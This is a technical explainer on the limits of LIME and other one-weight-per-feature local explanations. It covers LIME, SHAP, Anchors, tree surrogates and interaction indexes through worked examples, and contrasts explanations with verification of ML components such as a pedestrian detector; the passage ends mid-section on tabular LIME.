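# Limits of LIME and Other One-Dimensional Local Explanations for Evaluating Machine-Learning Models

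## How LIME explains a prediction, and what verifying a model requires

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) to help people decide whether to act on a model's output or whether to deploy the model. In *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), Knab, Marton and colleagues counted 21,343 papers citing it by January 2025 and pointed to applications in healthcare, finance and manufacturing.

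A machine-learning model turns an input into an output using patterns learned from data, rather than rules written by a programmer. A spam filter, for instance, takes an email and returns the probability that it is spam. Engineers usually build such a model into a larger system alongside ordinary software. The model's features are the parts of the input it uses, such as the words of an email, the patches of a photograph, or the columns in a table of patient records.

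Some models are simple enough to understand by inspecting them. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the weights show how much each feature affects the output. A random forest, which averages the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, is much harder to understand this way, and a neural network with billions of parameters is harder still. Many users therefore treat such models as black boxes, looking only at the inputs and outputs.

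LIME needs only that kind of access. It makes altered copies of one input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a small linear model to the results. The weights of this small model are the explanation. The small model is called a local surrogate because it has to imitate the large one well only near that input. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists "sneeze" and "headache" with weights in favour of flu and "no fatigue" with a weight against, and a doctor can compare that list with medical knowledge of flu.

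### The algorithm step by step

A classifier that returns the probability that a film review is positive may work on long vectors of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. LIME therefore also describes the review as a row of ones and zeros, where each distinct word has an entry of 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. For a photograph, the software first cuts the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, and each entry records whether a patch keeps its original appearance or turns grey. The unaltered input is a row of ones. In a table, according to Knab and colleagues, a column either keeps its value or takes a substitute, such as one drawn at random from a suitable distribution.

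LIME next makes perturbations, which are altered copies of the input. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the standard software does this for text. The software randomly chooses how many distinct words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely. It then picks that many words at random and deletes every occurrence of each, so if "good" appears ten times, all ten are deleted. By default, it makes 5,000 copies.

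LIME sends every copy to the model and records the output, which for a classifier is the probability of one class. It explains each class separately. Ribeiro and colleagues ran it on a photograph to which Google's Inception network gave a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador", and LIME highlighted different patches for each. For "electric guitar" it highlighted the fretboard, which made it look reasonable that the network had mistaken an acoustic guitar for an electric one.

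Copies close to the original should matter more than copies with most of the content gone. LIME therefore gives each copy a weight from an exponential kernel:

$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $z$ is an altered copy, and $D$ is a distance between them. LIME uses cosine distance, which is based on the angle between two vectors, for text and straight-line distance for images. The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls as the distance grows. With the text software's default width and its slightly different scaling of the formula, a copy that has lost half of its distinct words gets a weight of about 0.50, and one that has lost nine-tenths gets about 0.02. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width.

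What remains is to fit the surrogate. LIME looks for the solution of

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\Bigl[\,\Omega(g)+\sum_{z\in\mathcal{Z}}\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2\,\pi_x(z)\Bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the black box, and $f(z)$ is its output on a copy $z$. $z'$ is the same copy written as ones and zeros, and $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of all copies. $G$ is the family of allowed surrogates, here linear models, so $g(z')=w_g\cdot z'$ adds up the weights $w_g$ of the words that are still present. The sum is the weighted squared error, which squares the gap between surrogate and model on each copy, multiplies it by the copy's closeness weight, and adds up the results. $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if the surrogate uses at most $K$ words or patches and to infinity if it uses more, which caps the length of the explanation. "Argmin" means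 that the explanation, $\xi(x)$, is the surrogate with the lowest total of error plus penalty.

Finding the best $K$ features exactly would take too long, so the algorithm in the paper first selects $K$ features with the lasso, a regression whose penalty drives most weights to zero, and then computes their weights by least squares. The text software that Mardaoui and Garreau analysed fits the weights by ridge regression, which mildly penalises large weights, and adds an intercept (a constant term). With 5,000 copies and a few dozen words, the penalty hardly matters. In 2016, explaining a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, and explaining one from the Inception network took about ten minutes.

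LIME gives sensible explanations for models that are simple enough to understand without it. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, for a linear text model, the LIME weight of a word is close to the model's coefficient for that word multiplied by the word's numerical value in the document. For small decision trees, LIME gives large weights to the words that determine the prediction.

### SHAP, and why it belongs with LIME

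The best-known alternative is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They noticed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction with a formula of the same shape:

$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i$$

There are $M$ features, $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if not, $\phi_i$ is the number the explanation assigns to feature $i$, and $\phi_0$ is a starting value. Unlike LIME, SHAP sets the $\phi_i$ to Shapley values, which come from a game-theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Suppose the flu model returns 0.2 on average when it has no information on symptoms, 0.5 given only the sneeze, 0.3 given only the headache, and 0.9 given both. The sneeze adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes after the headache, so its Shapley value is 0.45, the average of the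 two. The headache adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes after the sneeze, which averages to 0.25. The starting value of 0.2 and the two contributions sum to 0.9, the model's actual output.

Lundberg and Lee call this exact sum local accuracy, the first of three properties they require. The second, missingness, means that a feature absent from the input gets zero. The third, consistency, means that a feature's number does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy all three within the additive formula. LIME's weights generally do not, because its designers chose the kernel and the penalty by judgement.

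A second theorem in the paper gives a kernel under which a LIME-style regression recovers Shapley values. With this kernel, SHAP averages over all the ways of building the input up from nothing, whereas LIME concentrates on small changes to the input. For a text of 15 distinct words, LIME's defaults give the copies that keep 14 words about 80 times the total weight of the copies that keep only one. SHAP's kernel gives those two groups equal weight, each four times the total weight of the copies that keep seven.

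A reader of the output can easily miss these differences. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, presents LIME and SHAP as two ways to explain why a patient received a particular prediction. Both methods return a feature attribution, a single number for each feature's contribution. They are one-dimensional in the sense that these numbers describe one output at one input and include no entry for an interaction, an effect that two features have only jointly. The guide calls LIME "not additive", but LIME's formula is additive in Lundberg and Lee's terms. It does not guarantee that the numbers sum to the model's output.

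### What the inventors of LIME claimed

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trusting a prediction from trusting a model. Trusting a prediction means being willing to act on it, as the doctor might with the flu diagnosis. Trusting a model means expecting it to behave reasonably once deployed. They wrote that a single explanation gives the user some understanding of a model's reliability but is "not sufficient" for judging the whole model.

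For the second kind of trust they offered SP-LIME (SP for "submodular pick"), which chooses a small and varied set of explained examples for a person to read. It starts by running LIME on each of $n$ inputs and arranging the sizes of the weights in a table $W$, with a row for each input and a column for each feature. A feature's overall importance is $I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$, so a word that matters in many documents scores higher than a word that matters in one. The person has time for $B$ explanations, and SP-LIME looks for the set $V$ of at most $B$ inputs with the highest coverage:

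$$c(V,W,I)=\sum_{j}\mathbb{1}_{[\exists i\in V:\,W_{ij}>0]}\,I_j$$

The bracket equals 1 if feature $j$ appears in at least one chosen explanation and 0 otherwise. A second example that displays the same words adds nothing to coverage, while an example with new words adds their importance. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so the algorithm repeatedly adds the input that increases coverage most, which guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage. Because coverage measures only which features appear in explanations, a set can score perfectly and still contain no example of a kind of input on which the model fails.

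Ribeiro and colleagues proposed using these explanations alongside held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on labelled data kept back from training. One of their examples shows why accuracy alone is not enough. A classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism reached 94% held-out accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts had the same pattern, so accuracy on them could not reveal the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested the method on simulated and human users, with encouraging results.

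*"Why Should I Trust You?"*, the paper that introduced LIME, describes two limits of the method. Switching image patches on and off cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is in every patch. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The paper proposes measuring how well the surrogate fits the model on the altered copies and showing the user the result. Ten years later, *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* recommends LIME for a quick look at a single prediction but advises against it for a consistent account of a model's predictions overall.

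### What it takes to verify a component

Deciding whether to deploy a model requires a different kind of evidence. The main definition of *verification* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology comes from the quality standard ISO 9000:2015: "Confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled." For a learned component, the University of York's *Verification of the learned model* requires evidence on all the defined operating scenarios in the defined environment, from tests or from analysis of the model itself. Verification therefore needs a specification that states precisely what the component must and must not do; a domain, which is the range of inputs over which the specification must hold; and evidence that covers the domain with a stated degree of confidence.

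A car that brakes automatically for pedestrians contains a component of this kind. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built one in a driving simulator and published the whole safety argument in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and the car brakes if it finds one. The car can fail to brake for a person or brake hard for nothing, and either error can kill someone.

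The domain is deliberately limited to single-lane rural asphalt roads in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The specification sets numerical requirements for the detector's performance in this domain. To gather evidence, Borg and colleagues ran the detector on 208,884 simulated images not used in its training, first alone and then with an added filter that rejects images unlike the training data.

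| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians recognised within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false detections. Adding the filter fixed that but caused more missed pedestrians. In the last row, the written requirement allows repeated misses in 1% of sequences, but the results were judged against 3%, and the figure with the filter lies between the two. Borg and colleagues concluded that the component met all its requirements. An outsider can dispute that conclusion for the fourth requirement because both the requirement and the measurement are written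 down.

Average accuracy is a much weaker standard. The detector on its own found 97.9% of all pedestrians in the test images, but only 84% of those partly hidden behind something. Partly hidden pedestrians appeared in only 1,031 images, so missing all of them would have lowered the overall figure by less than half a percentage point. An average also counts all errors equally. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), the method that Borg and colleagues followed, notes that reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30, and warns against relying on any single measure.

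None of the numerical limits applied specifically to hidden pedestrians, so verification could miss poor performance on them. A component that meets an incomplete specification can still be dangerous, and the AMLAS guidance acknowledges that a complete set of requirements is very hard to write for tasks like perception.

Debugging, by contrast, starts from a failure and looks for a cause to repair. During development, Borg and colleagues found that the network could not tell pedestrians from simple geometric shapes until they added images of cylinders to its training data. Understanding one failure well is enough to make debugging worthwhile, but repairing faults does not establish an upper limit on how many remain.

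LIME is best suited to work close to debugging. Run on one camera frame, it could show that the patches behind a "pedestrian" prediction lay on a shadow beside the road, and an engineer would be right to act on that. If the patches lay on a person's legs and torso, the engineer would learn about that frame but would still need other evidence to determine the miss rate within 50 metres. The models in Borg and colleagues' system gave no explanations of their outputs, and verification went ahead without them.

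Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, applied both explanation and verification to one model. The model predicts from four measurements whether an earthquake will make the ground at a site slide sideways, and it was right on 82.5% of test sites. Kumar wrote four rules that such a model should satisfy and checked them with a solver, a program that can test a rule against every possible input in the stated ranges. The model violated all four. Under one rule, the model should not predict sliding at a site with groundwater deeper than 5 metres, but it gave sliding a probability of 91% at an input with groundwater at 5.65 metres. For that prediction, SHAP attributed +1.67 to distance to the nearest free face (such as a riverbank), +0.61 to shaking, +0.52 to slope, and the smallest contribution, −0.12, to groundwater depth. These numbers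 correctly describe how the model reached its answer, but they don't show that the answer violates a rule, so an engineer could easily find it plausible.

Kumar chose the 5-metre limit for this dataset, so the violation is relative to that choice. Explanations had also been useful on the same problem. Earlier researchers had noticed from a similar model's SHAP values that stronger shaking sometimes lowered the predicted risk, which makes no physical sense. Kumar's solver confirmed the fault with a specific case, in which raising peak ground acceleration from 0.42 g to 0.52 g reduced the model's score. After the model was retrained with a constraint on the direction of each feature's effect, the solver could also prove, as no number of SHAP plots could, that this fault was gone for every input in the domain.

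## What one weight per feature leaves out

"One-dimensional" is not a standard term for explanations like LIME's. The closest established term is "univariate", which *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions* (Masoomi, Hill and colleagues, 2023) uses for methods that score each feature separately. A one-dimensional explanation does that too, but it also covers only one output at a time, and its surrogate varies along a single direction in input space.

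The surrogate has a single direction because its formula is a weighted sum. A review with 35 distinct words has 35 weights, which together define one direction. Two altered copies with the same weighted sum get the same output from the surrogate, regardless of which words are missing. The output rises at a constant rate along that direction, so the surrogate cannot represent a word that raises the output in one context and lowers it in another.

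LIME explains one output at a time, which causes trouble when the question is how a model chooses between two answers. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) ran LIME on a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball. An image classifier had labelled it "tennis ball" with a probability of 99.56%, followed by "golden retriever" (0.42%) and "Labrador retriever" (0.02%). LIME fitted a separate surrogate for each label. The patches on the dog's face counted for both breeds, and the ball counted against both. One other patch counted for the golden retriever, and a patch that included the ball's white stripe counted against the Labrador. Sokol and Flach found it difficult to tell from these separate explanations how the model distinguishes the breeds.

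### Two words and three models

Suppose a model's output depends only on which of two words a review contains, and the review to be explained contains both. An AND model outputs 1 only if both words are present. An OR model outputs 1 if at least one is present. An exclusive-or (XOR) model outputs 1 if exactly one is present, so its output for this review is 0. Keeping or removing each word gives four versions of the review: intact, without the first word, without the second, and without either. A simplified LIME can use each version once, with no random sampling, and fit a linear surrogate with an intercept by least squares.

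If all four versions count equally, the best surrogate for AND is $-\tfrac14+\tfrac12 z_1+\tfrac12 z_2$, where $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if not. The best surrogate for OR is $\tfrac14+\tfrac12 z_1+\tfrac12 z_2$. The two models get the same weights, although deleting one word flips the output of the AND model but not that of the OR model. The best surrogate for XOR is the constant $\tfrac12$, so both words get a weight of zero, although deleting either one flips the output. SHAP gives the same weights for all three models if it treats missing words as deleted.

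The difference between AND and OR may matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to deploy a model. A pedestrian detector that needs both a head and legs will miss a person whose legs are hidden behind a hedge, while a detector that needs only one will not. Yet on a frame with a fully visible pedestrian, an explanation with one weight per feature could give the head and the legs the same weights for both detectors.

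These numbers follow from a theorem in game theory. In *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, Marichal and Mathonet (2010) showed that when players join a coalition independently of one another, a player's coefficient in the best linear approximation is the average change in the outcome when that player joins, taken over all the coalitions the others might form. The same result applies when the players are words. Under AND, adding the first word changes the output by 1 if the second word is present and by 0 if it is absent, which averages to 1/2. Under OR, the changes are 0 and 1, with the same average. Under XOR, they are −1 and +1, which average to 0.

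LIME's kernel makes this a weighted average. Suppose that each deletion multiplies a copy's weight by a closeness factor $a$ between 0 and 1. The intact review then has weight 1, each version with one deletion has weight $a$, and the version with neither word has weight $a^2$. The second word is present in a share $1/(1+a)$ of the total weight, and the weight of each word becomes

$$w_{\text{AND}}=\frac{1}{1+a},\qquad w_{\text{OR}}=\frac{a}{1+a},\qquad w_{\text{XOR}}=-\frac{1-a}{1+a}$$

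The table gives the results for equal weighting ($a=1$) and for a fairly narrow kernel ($a=1/4$). It also gives R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces.

| Model | Output after deleting one word | Weight of each word, $a=1$ | R², $a=1$ | Weight of each word, $a=1/4$ | R², $a=1/4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | changes from 1 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
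| OR | stays at 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| XOR | changes from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.53 |

As $a$ approaches zero, the weights approach 1 for AND, 0 for OR and −1 for XOR. A narrow kernel therefore gives the three models different weights, and each weight correctly measures the effect of deleting that one word. But the OR model's near-zero weights make both words look irrelevant, even though its output depends only on them.

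LIME's default settings for text fall between these extremes. Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas imply that, in a review with 35 distinct words, each word of an AND pair gets a weight about 0.64 higher than an irrelevant word, and each word of an OR pair about 0.36 higher. A reader who already knew that the model was either an AND or an OR could tell which from the weights, but with a real model, a weight of 0.36 could just as well come from a word with a modest effect of its own.

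R² gives a partial warning. With equal weighting it is 0 for XOR, which shows that the zero weights do not mean the words are irrelevant. For AND and OR it is 2/3, so the reader learns that the surrogate has missed something but not what. With a narrow kernel, R² for OR is $2a/(1+2a)$, which falls towards zero along with the surrogate's weights. The surrogate's average error also falls towards zero, because almost all the kernel's weight lies on versions where the output is 1, so someone who checked only the error would think the fit was excellent.

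### The same patterns in real models

OR patterns are common wherever a decision has several sufficient reasons. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, describe a loan applicant with an income of 20,000 and debts of 90,000. Raising only the income or lowering only the debts may well not be enough to get the loan. Patel et al. consider it unreasonable to conclude that neither affected the rejection. An applicant who received two weights near zero would not know what to change.

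Sokol and Flach found a similar redundancy in a neural network. Inception v3 gave a photograph an 83% probability of showing an "Eskimo dog", and LIME gave its two most important patches weights of about 0.4 and 0.3. When they covered everything except the first patch, the probability was still 77%. Uncovering the second patch as well raised it to 81%, a gain of 4 percentage points rather than the roughly 30 implied by the patch's weight. The method of covering may partly explain this, since LIME's software replaces each patch with its average colour, which can leave the dog's outline visible.

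Negation in text combines both kinds of effect. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, used LIME to explain a prediction by a neural network they had trained to classify the sentiment of reviews. LIME gave "not" a positive weight because it occurred with "bad". A reader who applied that weight to a sentence containing "not good" would get the direction of the word's effect wrong. Patel and colleagues report the opposite result for a review that ends "it is not a bad movie". Their model classified the review as positive, and LIME gave strongly negative weights to both "not" and "bad", even though the model would classify the review as negative if either word were missing.

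The average effect of a word can be positive or negative depending on the weighting. Suppose the probability of a positive review is 0.6 with both "not" and "bad", 0.1 with only one of them, and 0.9 with neither. Adding "not" raises the probability by 0.5 if "bad" is present and lowers it by 0.8 if "bad" is absent. The average is −0.15 with equal weighting and +0.24 with $a=1/4$. A reader could not tell from either average that "not" reverses the effect of "bad".

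### A cause that is not among the features

A list of weights can miss more than joint effects. In Ribeiro and colleagues' sepia example, where a model labels photographs "retro" by their tint, the problem is the choice of features, and even a perfect surrogate would not fix it.

Suppose a model's output is the share of a picture that is sepia, and LIME divides an all-sepia picture into 50 equal patches and turns the hidden ones grey. The model is exactly linear in the patches, so each patch gets a weight of 0.02, and R² is 1 if the surrogate can use all 50. If the explanation can include only ten, LIME has to choose among equally important patches, and the ten it picks might happen to show a hat and a face. A reader could easily conclude that the model recognises old-fashioned clothes.

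If an engineer suspected the tint, they could add a feature that switches the whole picture between sepia and normal colour, and its weight would reveal the cause. This works only for causes someone has already thought of. The richer surrogates below have this limit too, because they describe the model in terms of the same patches or words.

### Rules

Anchors, which LIME's inventors proposed in 2018, replaces the list of weights with an if-then rule. An anchor is a set of conditions that hold for the explained input and are enough, almost regardless of everything else, to keep the model's prediction the same. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the presence of both "not" and "bad". The precision of a rule $A$ measures how reliably it works:

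$$\operatorname{prec}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{D(z\mid A)}\bigl[\mathbb{1}_{f(z)=f(x)}\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the input being explained, $f$ is the model, and $D(z\mid A)$ is the distribution of altered copies $z$ of $x$ that satisfy the rule $A$. The precision is the share of those copies that get the same prediction as $x$, and Ribeiro and colleagues required it to be at least 95%. Among the rules that qualify, the method searches for the one with the highest coverage, which is the share of all altered copies that satisfy the rule.

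With 35 words there are about 34 billion possible rules, far too many to check. The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most promising candidates at each step. It sends more copies to the model only when it needs them to decide which candidates are best. Because precision is estimated from a sample of copies, the precision requirement holds only with high probability.

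The anchor for the AND model is both words, and the anchor for the OR model is either word alone, so the rule distinguishes the two models where equal weights did not. For XOR the anchor is both words, as it is for AND. A rule gives a sufficient condition for the prediction but does not describe what happens when the condition fails.

An anchor gives only one sufficient condition for a prediction, even when there are several. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, tested Anchors and LIME on classifiers whose rules they had written themselves. One classifier returned "positive" if a review contained both "not" and "bad", or if it contained "good". For a review with all three words, the anchor was "good" alone, the same as for a classifier that looked only for "good". LIME gave all three words positive weights, with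 the highest for "good". But when a classifier looked for either "not" and "bad" together or "very" and "good" together, LIME gave all four words equal weights, so the weights did not show which words were paired.

Lopardo and Garreau also found that repeating a word could remove it from the anchor. Their classifier required both "very" and "good", no matter how often "very" appeared. The anchor contained both words when "very" appeared four times, but only "good" when it appeared five times. This happens because the software deletes each occurrence independently with a probability of one half. All four copies of "very" disappear 6.25% of the time, so "good" alone has a precision of 93.75% and falls short of the 95% threshold. With five copies, its precision rises to 96.9%, which is enough to pass.

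One clear advantage of rules is that a reader knows when they apply. Ribeiro and colleagues tested rules, called anchors, on three datasets (income, reoffending and loans) with three types of model each. When an anchor applied to a new case, it correctly predicted the model's output 93.4% to 99.7% of the time on average. LIME's weights, applied to every new case, were right 65.7% to 81.0% of the time. But the average anchor applied to between 1.1% and 28.6% of the new cases, depending on the dataset and the model.

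Coverage is worst when a prediction is a close call. One model gave a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine conditions, including his age band, race, education and occupation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a LIME explanation may be preferable in such a case. Coverage can also be low when the model is complex. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) found that Anchors produced rules with relatively high coverage for decision trees and random forests but not for LightGBM, a more complex combination of trees.

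### Trees

A decision tree can represent joint effects because the feature it tests at one branch may depend on the result of an earlier test. With two words as features, a tree with four leaves can reproduce AND, OR and XOR exactly. Sokol and Flach's LIMEtree uses a tree as the surrogate, and each leaf holds the probabilities of several classes, so one explanation covers the choice between them.

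When the tennis ball in the dog photograph was hidden, the surrogate tree's choice between the breeds depended on one patch of the dog's face. The tree favoured "golden retriever" if the patch was visible and "Labrador retriever" if it was not. LIME's separate lists of weights did not show this, and the patch had a positive weight for both breeds.

Sokol and Flach merged the patches of this photograph into eight and built a complete tree, with a leaf for every combination of visible and hidden patches. The tree showed that the patch with the ball was less decisive than its very large LIME weight for "tennis ball" suggested. When that patch was visible but two neighbouring patches were hidden, the model's prediction changed to "golden retriever", with a probability of 91%. The ball patch and either neighbour were enough for "tennis ball", with a probability of 90% for one pair and 66% for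 the other.

A complete tree over $d$ on/off features has $2^d$ leaves, which is 256 for eight patches, 2,048 for the 11 patches of the Eskimo dog, and about 34 billion for a review with 35 distinct words. LIMEtree can also guarantee a weaker form of accuracy for smaller trees. For each leaf, it stores the model's output for the copy with the fewest hidden patches. The tree is then exact for that copy, but the model may give a different output for other copies that reach the same leaf.

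Smaller trees can still fit much better than a linear surrogate. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) compared three surrogates for a neural network on eight tabular datasets. A neural decision tree is built from an ordinary tree by making its yes-or-no splits gradual, then adjusting them all together to match the model more closely. The figures below are R² on altered copies, for four of the eight datasets.

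| Data | Linear surrogate | Ordinary tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames Housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The neural decision tree fitted better than the linear surrogate on seven of the eight tables. On the eighth, Ames Housing, the linear surrogate beat both trees. On California Housing, the linear surrogate left 70% of the variation unexplained. Not all of that need come from interactions, because a tree can also fit a single feature whose effect rises and then levels off, which a straight line cannot.

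The neural decision tree fits better than the linear surrogate, but its explanations are less repeatable. When Bouyahia and Kalogeratos recomputed explanations of the same input from fresh random copies, the average similarity on Digits was 0.98 for the linear surrogate and 0.82 for the tree, where 1 means that the weights keep the same proportions. To make this comparison, they reduced each surrogate to a list of feature importances. Their method can also return rules, but a user who asks for the importances gets only one number per feature, which hides the joint effects that the tree captured.

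### Interaction scores

A more direct remedy is to keep the weighted sum and add terms for pairs. Patel and colleagues start from the surrogate

$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_i \phi_i z'_i+\sum_{i<j}\phi_{ij}\,z'_i z'_j$$

The surrogate adds the new number $\phi_{ij}$ only when features $i$ and $j$ are both present. For two features, it equals the output with both, minus the output with the first alone, minus the output with the second alone, plus the output with neither. That gives +1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for XOR. A positive value means the features do more together than separately, and a negative value means they overlap or work against each other. The surrogate now fits all four versions of the two-word review exactly, so the kernel width no longer affects the answer.

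With more features, the score of a pair depends on which others are present. The Banzhaf interaction index takes the average:

$$I(\{i,j\})=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-2}}\sum_{T}\bigl[v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)\bigr]$$

Here $n is the number of features, $T$ runs over every subset of the $n-2$ features other than $i$ and $j$, and $v(T)$ is the change in the model's output when the features in $T$ have their actual values and the rest have reference values, such as zero or the average. The index equals $\phi_{ij}$ in the least-squares fit with pair terms that weights every combination equally. The same construction works for groups of three or more features.

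Patel and colleagues proved that this index is the only one that meets four requirements. One is that the score of a merged feature should equal the sum of the scores of its parts. For example, if one program splits "isn't" into "is" and "n't" and another leaves it whole, the score of the whole word should equal the scores of the two pieces added together. Shapley values do not meet this requirement. Whether that counts against them depends on how much the requirement matters to the user, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the case for their index rests on the four requirements.

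Averaging a pair's interaction over the other features can hide how it depends on them, just as one weight per feature can hide how each feature's effect depends on the others. Marichal and Mathonet give the example of a majority vote among three players. If the third player votes yes, one more yes vote is enough to win, so the other two behave like OR and their interaction is −1. If the third votes no, both of the others are needed, so they behave like AND and their interaction is +1. With equal weighting, the average is 0 for every pair. A surrogate with pair terms would then fit the vote no better than a plain linear one, with an R² of 0.75 in both cases, and a reader might take the zeros to mean that the features act independently. Averaging can hide interactions of any order in this way. If a model's output depends on whether the number of features present, out of $k$, is odd or even,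 equal weighting gives zero for every term that involves fewer than $k$ of them.

Including higher-order joint effects quickly becomes impractical, because a surrogate with all joint effects of up to $k$ of $n$ features has $\sum_{s=0}^{k}\binom{n}{s}$ coefficients, counting the constant.

| Largest group of features | 11 image patches | 35 distinct words |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | 12 | 36 |
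| Pairs | 67 | 631 |
| Triples | 232 | 7,176 |
| All features | 2,048 | about 34 billion |

For the 35-word review, a surrogate with triples has more coefficients than the 5,000 copies LIME makes by default, so those copies could not determine them all. Pair scores are feasible to compute, but few people would read all 595. Masoomi and colleagues present pairwise effects as a directed graph, where users can look for groups of interchangeable features, such as the two words of the OR model. An engineer who already suspects a particular pair can test the model directly on the four combinations, without using an explanation method.

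## What counts as local: neighbourhoods, artificial inputs and sampling noise

LIME rests on the premise that even a complicated model looks simple from close enough. For a smooth function this is a fact of calculus. If a model has one feature $x$, then for a small step $h$

$$f(x+h)\approx f(x)+f'(x)\,h$$

and the error shrinks with the square of $h$, so halving the step cuts the error to about a quarter. A straight line therefore fits a smooth model as well as anyone could want, as long as the altered copies lie close enough to the input.

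Decision trees and random forests give the same output over a whole block of inputs and then jump, so every slope is zero at a small enough scale. Narrowing LIME's kernel to get a more local explanation changes how much each copy counts but doesn't move the copies closer to the original. For text and images, the closest possible copy is missing one word or one patch.

### One curve and two kernel widths

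The function $f(x)=x^3-x$ falls between about −0.58 and 0.58 and rises everywhere else. Its slope at $x=0$ is −1. Suppose LIME explains the output at $x=0$ by sampling points from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and gives each point $x$ the weight $\exp(-x^2/\sigma^2)$. The weighted points then follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $s^2=\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+2)$. The best-fitting line has slope $3s^2-1$, which is the average slope of the curve over that distribution.

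| Kernel width σ | Slope of surrogate | R² | Useful share of copies, one feature | Useful share of copies, ten features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.94 | 0.997 | 20% | about 1 in 11 million |
| 2 | +1.00 | 0.27 | 94% | 55% |

With the wide kernel, the surrogate's slope has the wrong sign. It would lead a reader to think that a small increase in $x$ raises the output, which is true of the curve as a whole but false at the input. The narrow kernel gets the slope nearly right, but only in a small region. At $x=2$, the narrow surrogate returns −1.9, while the model returns 6.

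The last two columns show how much information is lost with the narrow kernel. They give the number of equally weighted copies that would be as informative as the weighted ones, as a share of all the copies made. The ten-feature column assumes that nine more features vary in the same way without affecting the output. These features still add to the distance, so hardly any copy counts as close. LIME's default 5,000 copies would have a total weight of about 0.000015, so even a mild ridge penalty would pull every slope to zero.

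*S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) reports how kernel width affected LIME's explanations of a random forest that classifies wines. At a width of 0.1, all of LIME's feature weights were zero, because nearly all the kernel's weight lay on the original input and a single point does not determine a slope. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed which features ranked highest. For two wines examined closely, the surrogate never reproduced more than 60% of the variation in the model's outputs, whatever the width.

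On/off features make the problem worse. The nearest altered copy of an image has one patch switched off and is at a distance of 1, so a kernel of width 0.1 gives it a weight of $e^{-100}$. In the two-word example, narrowing the kernel made each word's coefficient approach the effect of deleting that word, but that calculation used exact arithmetic and no penalty.

### What LIME's weights measure on a table

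A moderate width avoids this collapse but does not make the weights easy to interpret. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what LIME computes on a table when the model is itself linear, which should be the easiest case. The software splits each column's range into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. To make a copy, it picks a bin for each column at random and draws a value from that bin. The surrogate's only input for each column is whether the copy's value is in the same bin as the original (1) or not (0).

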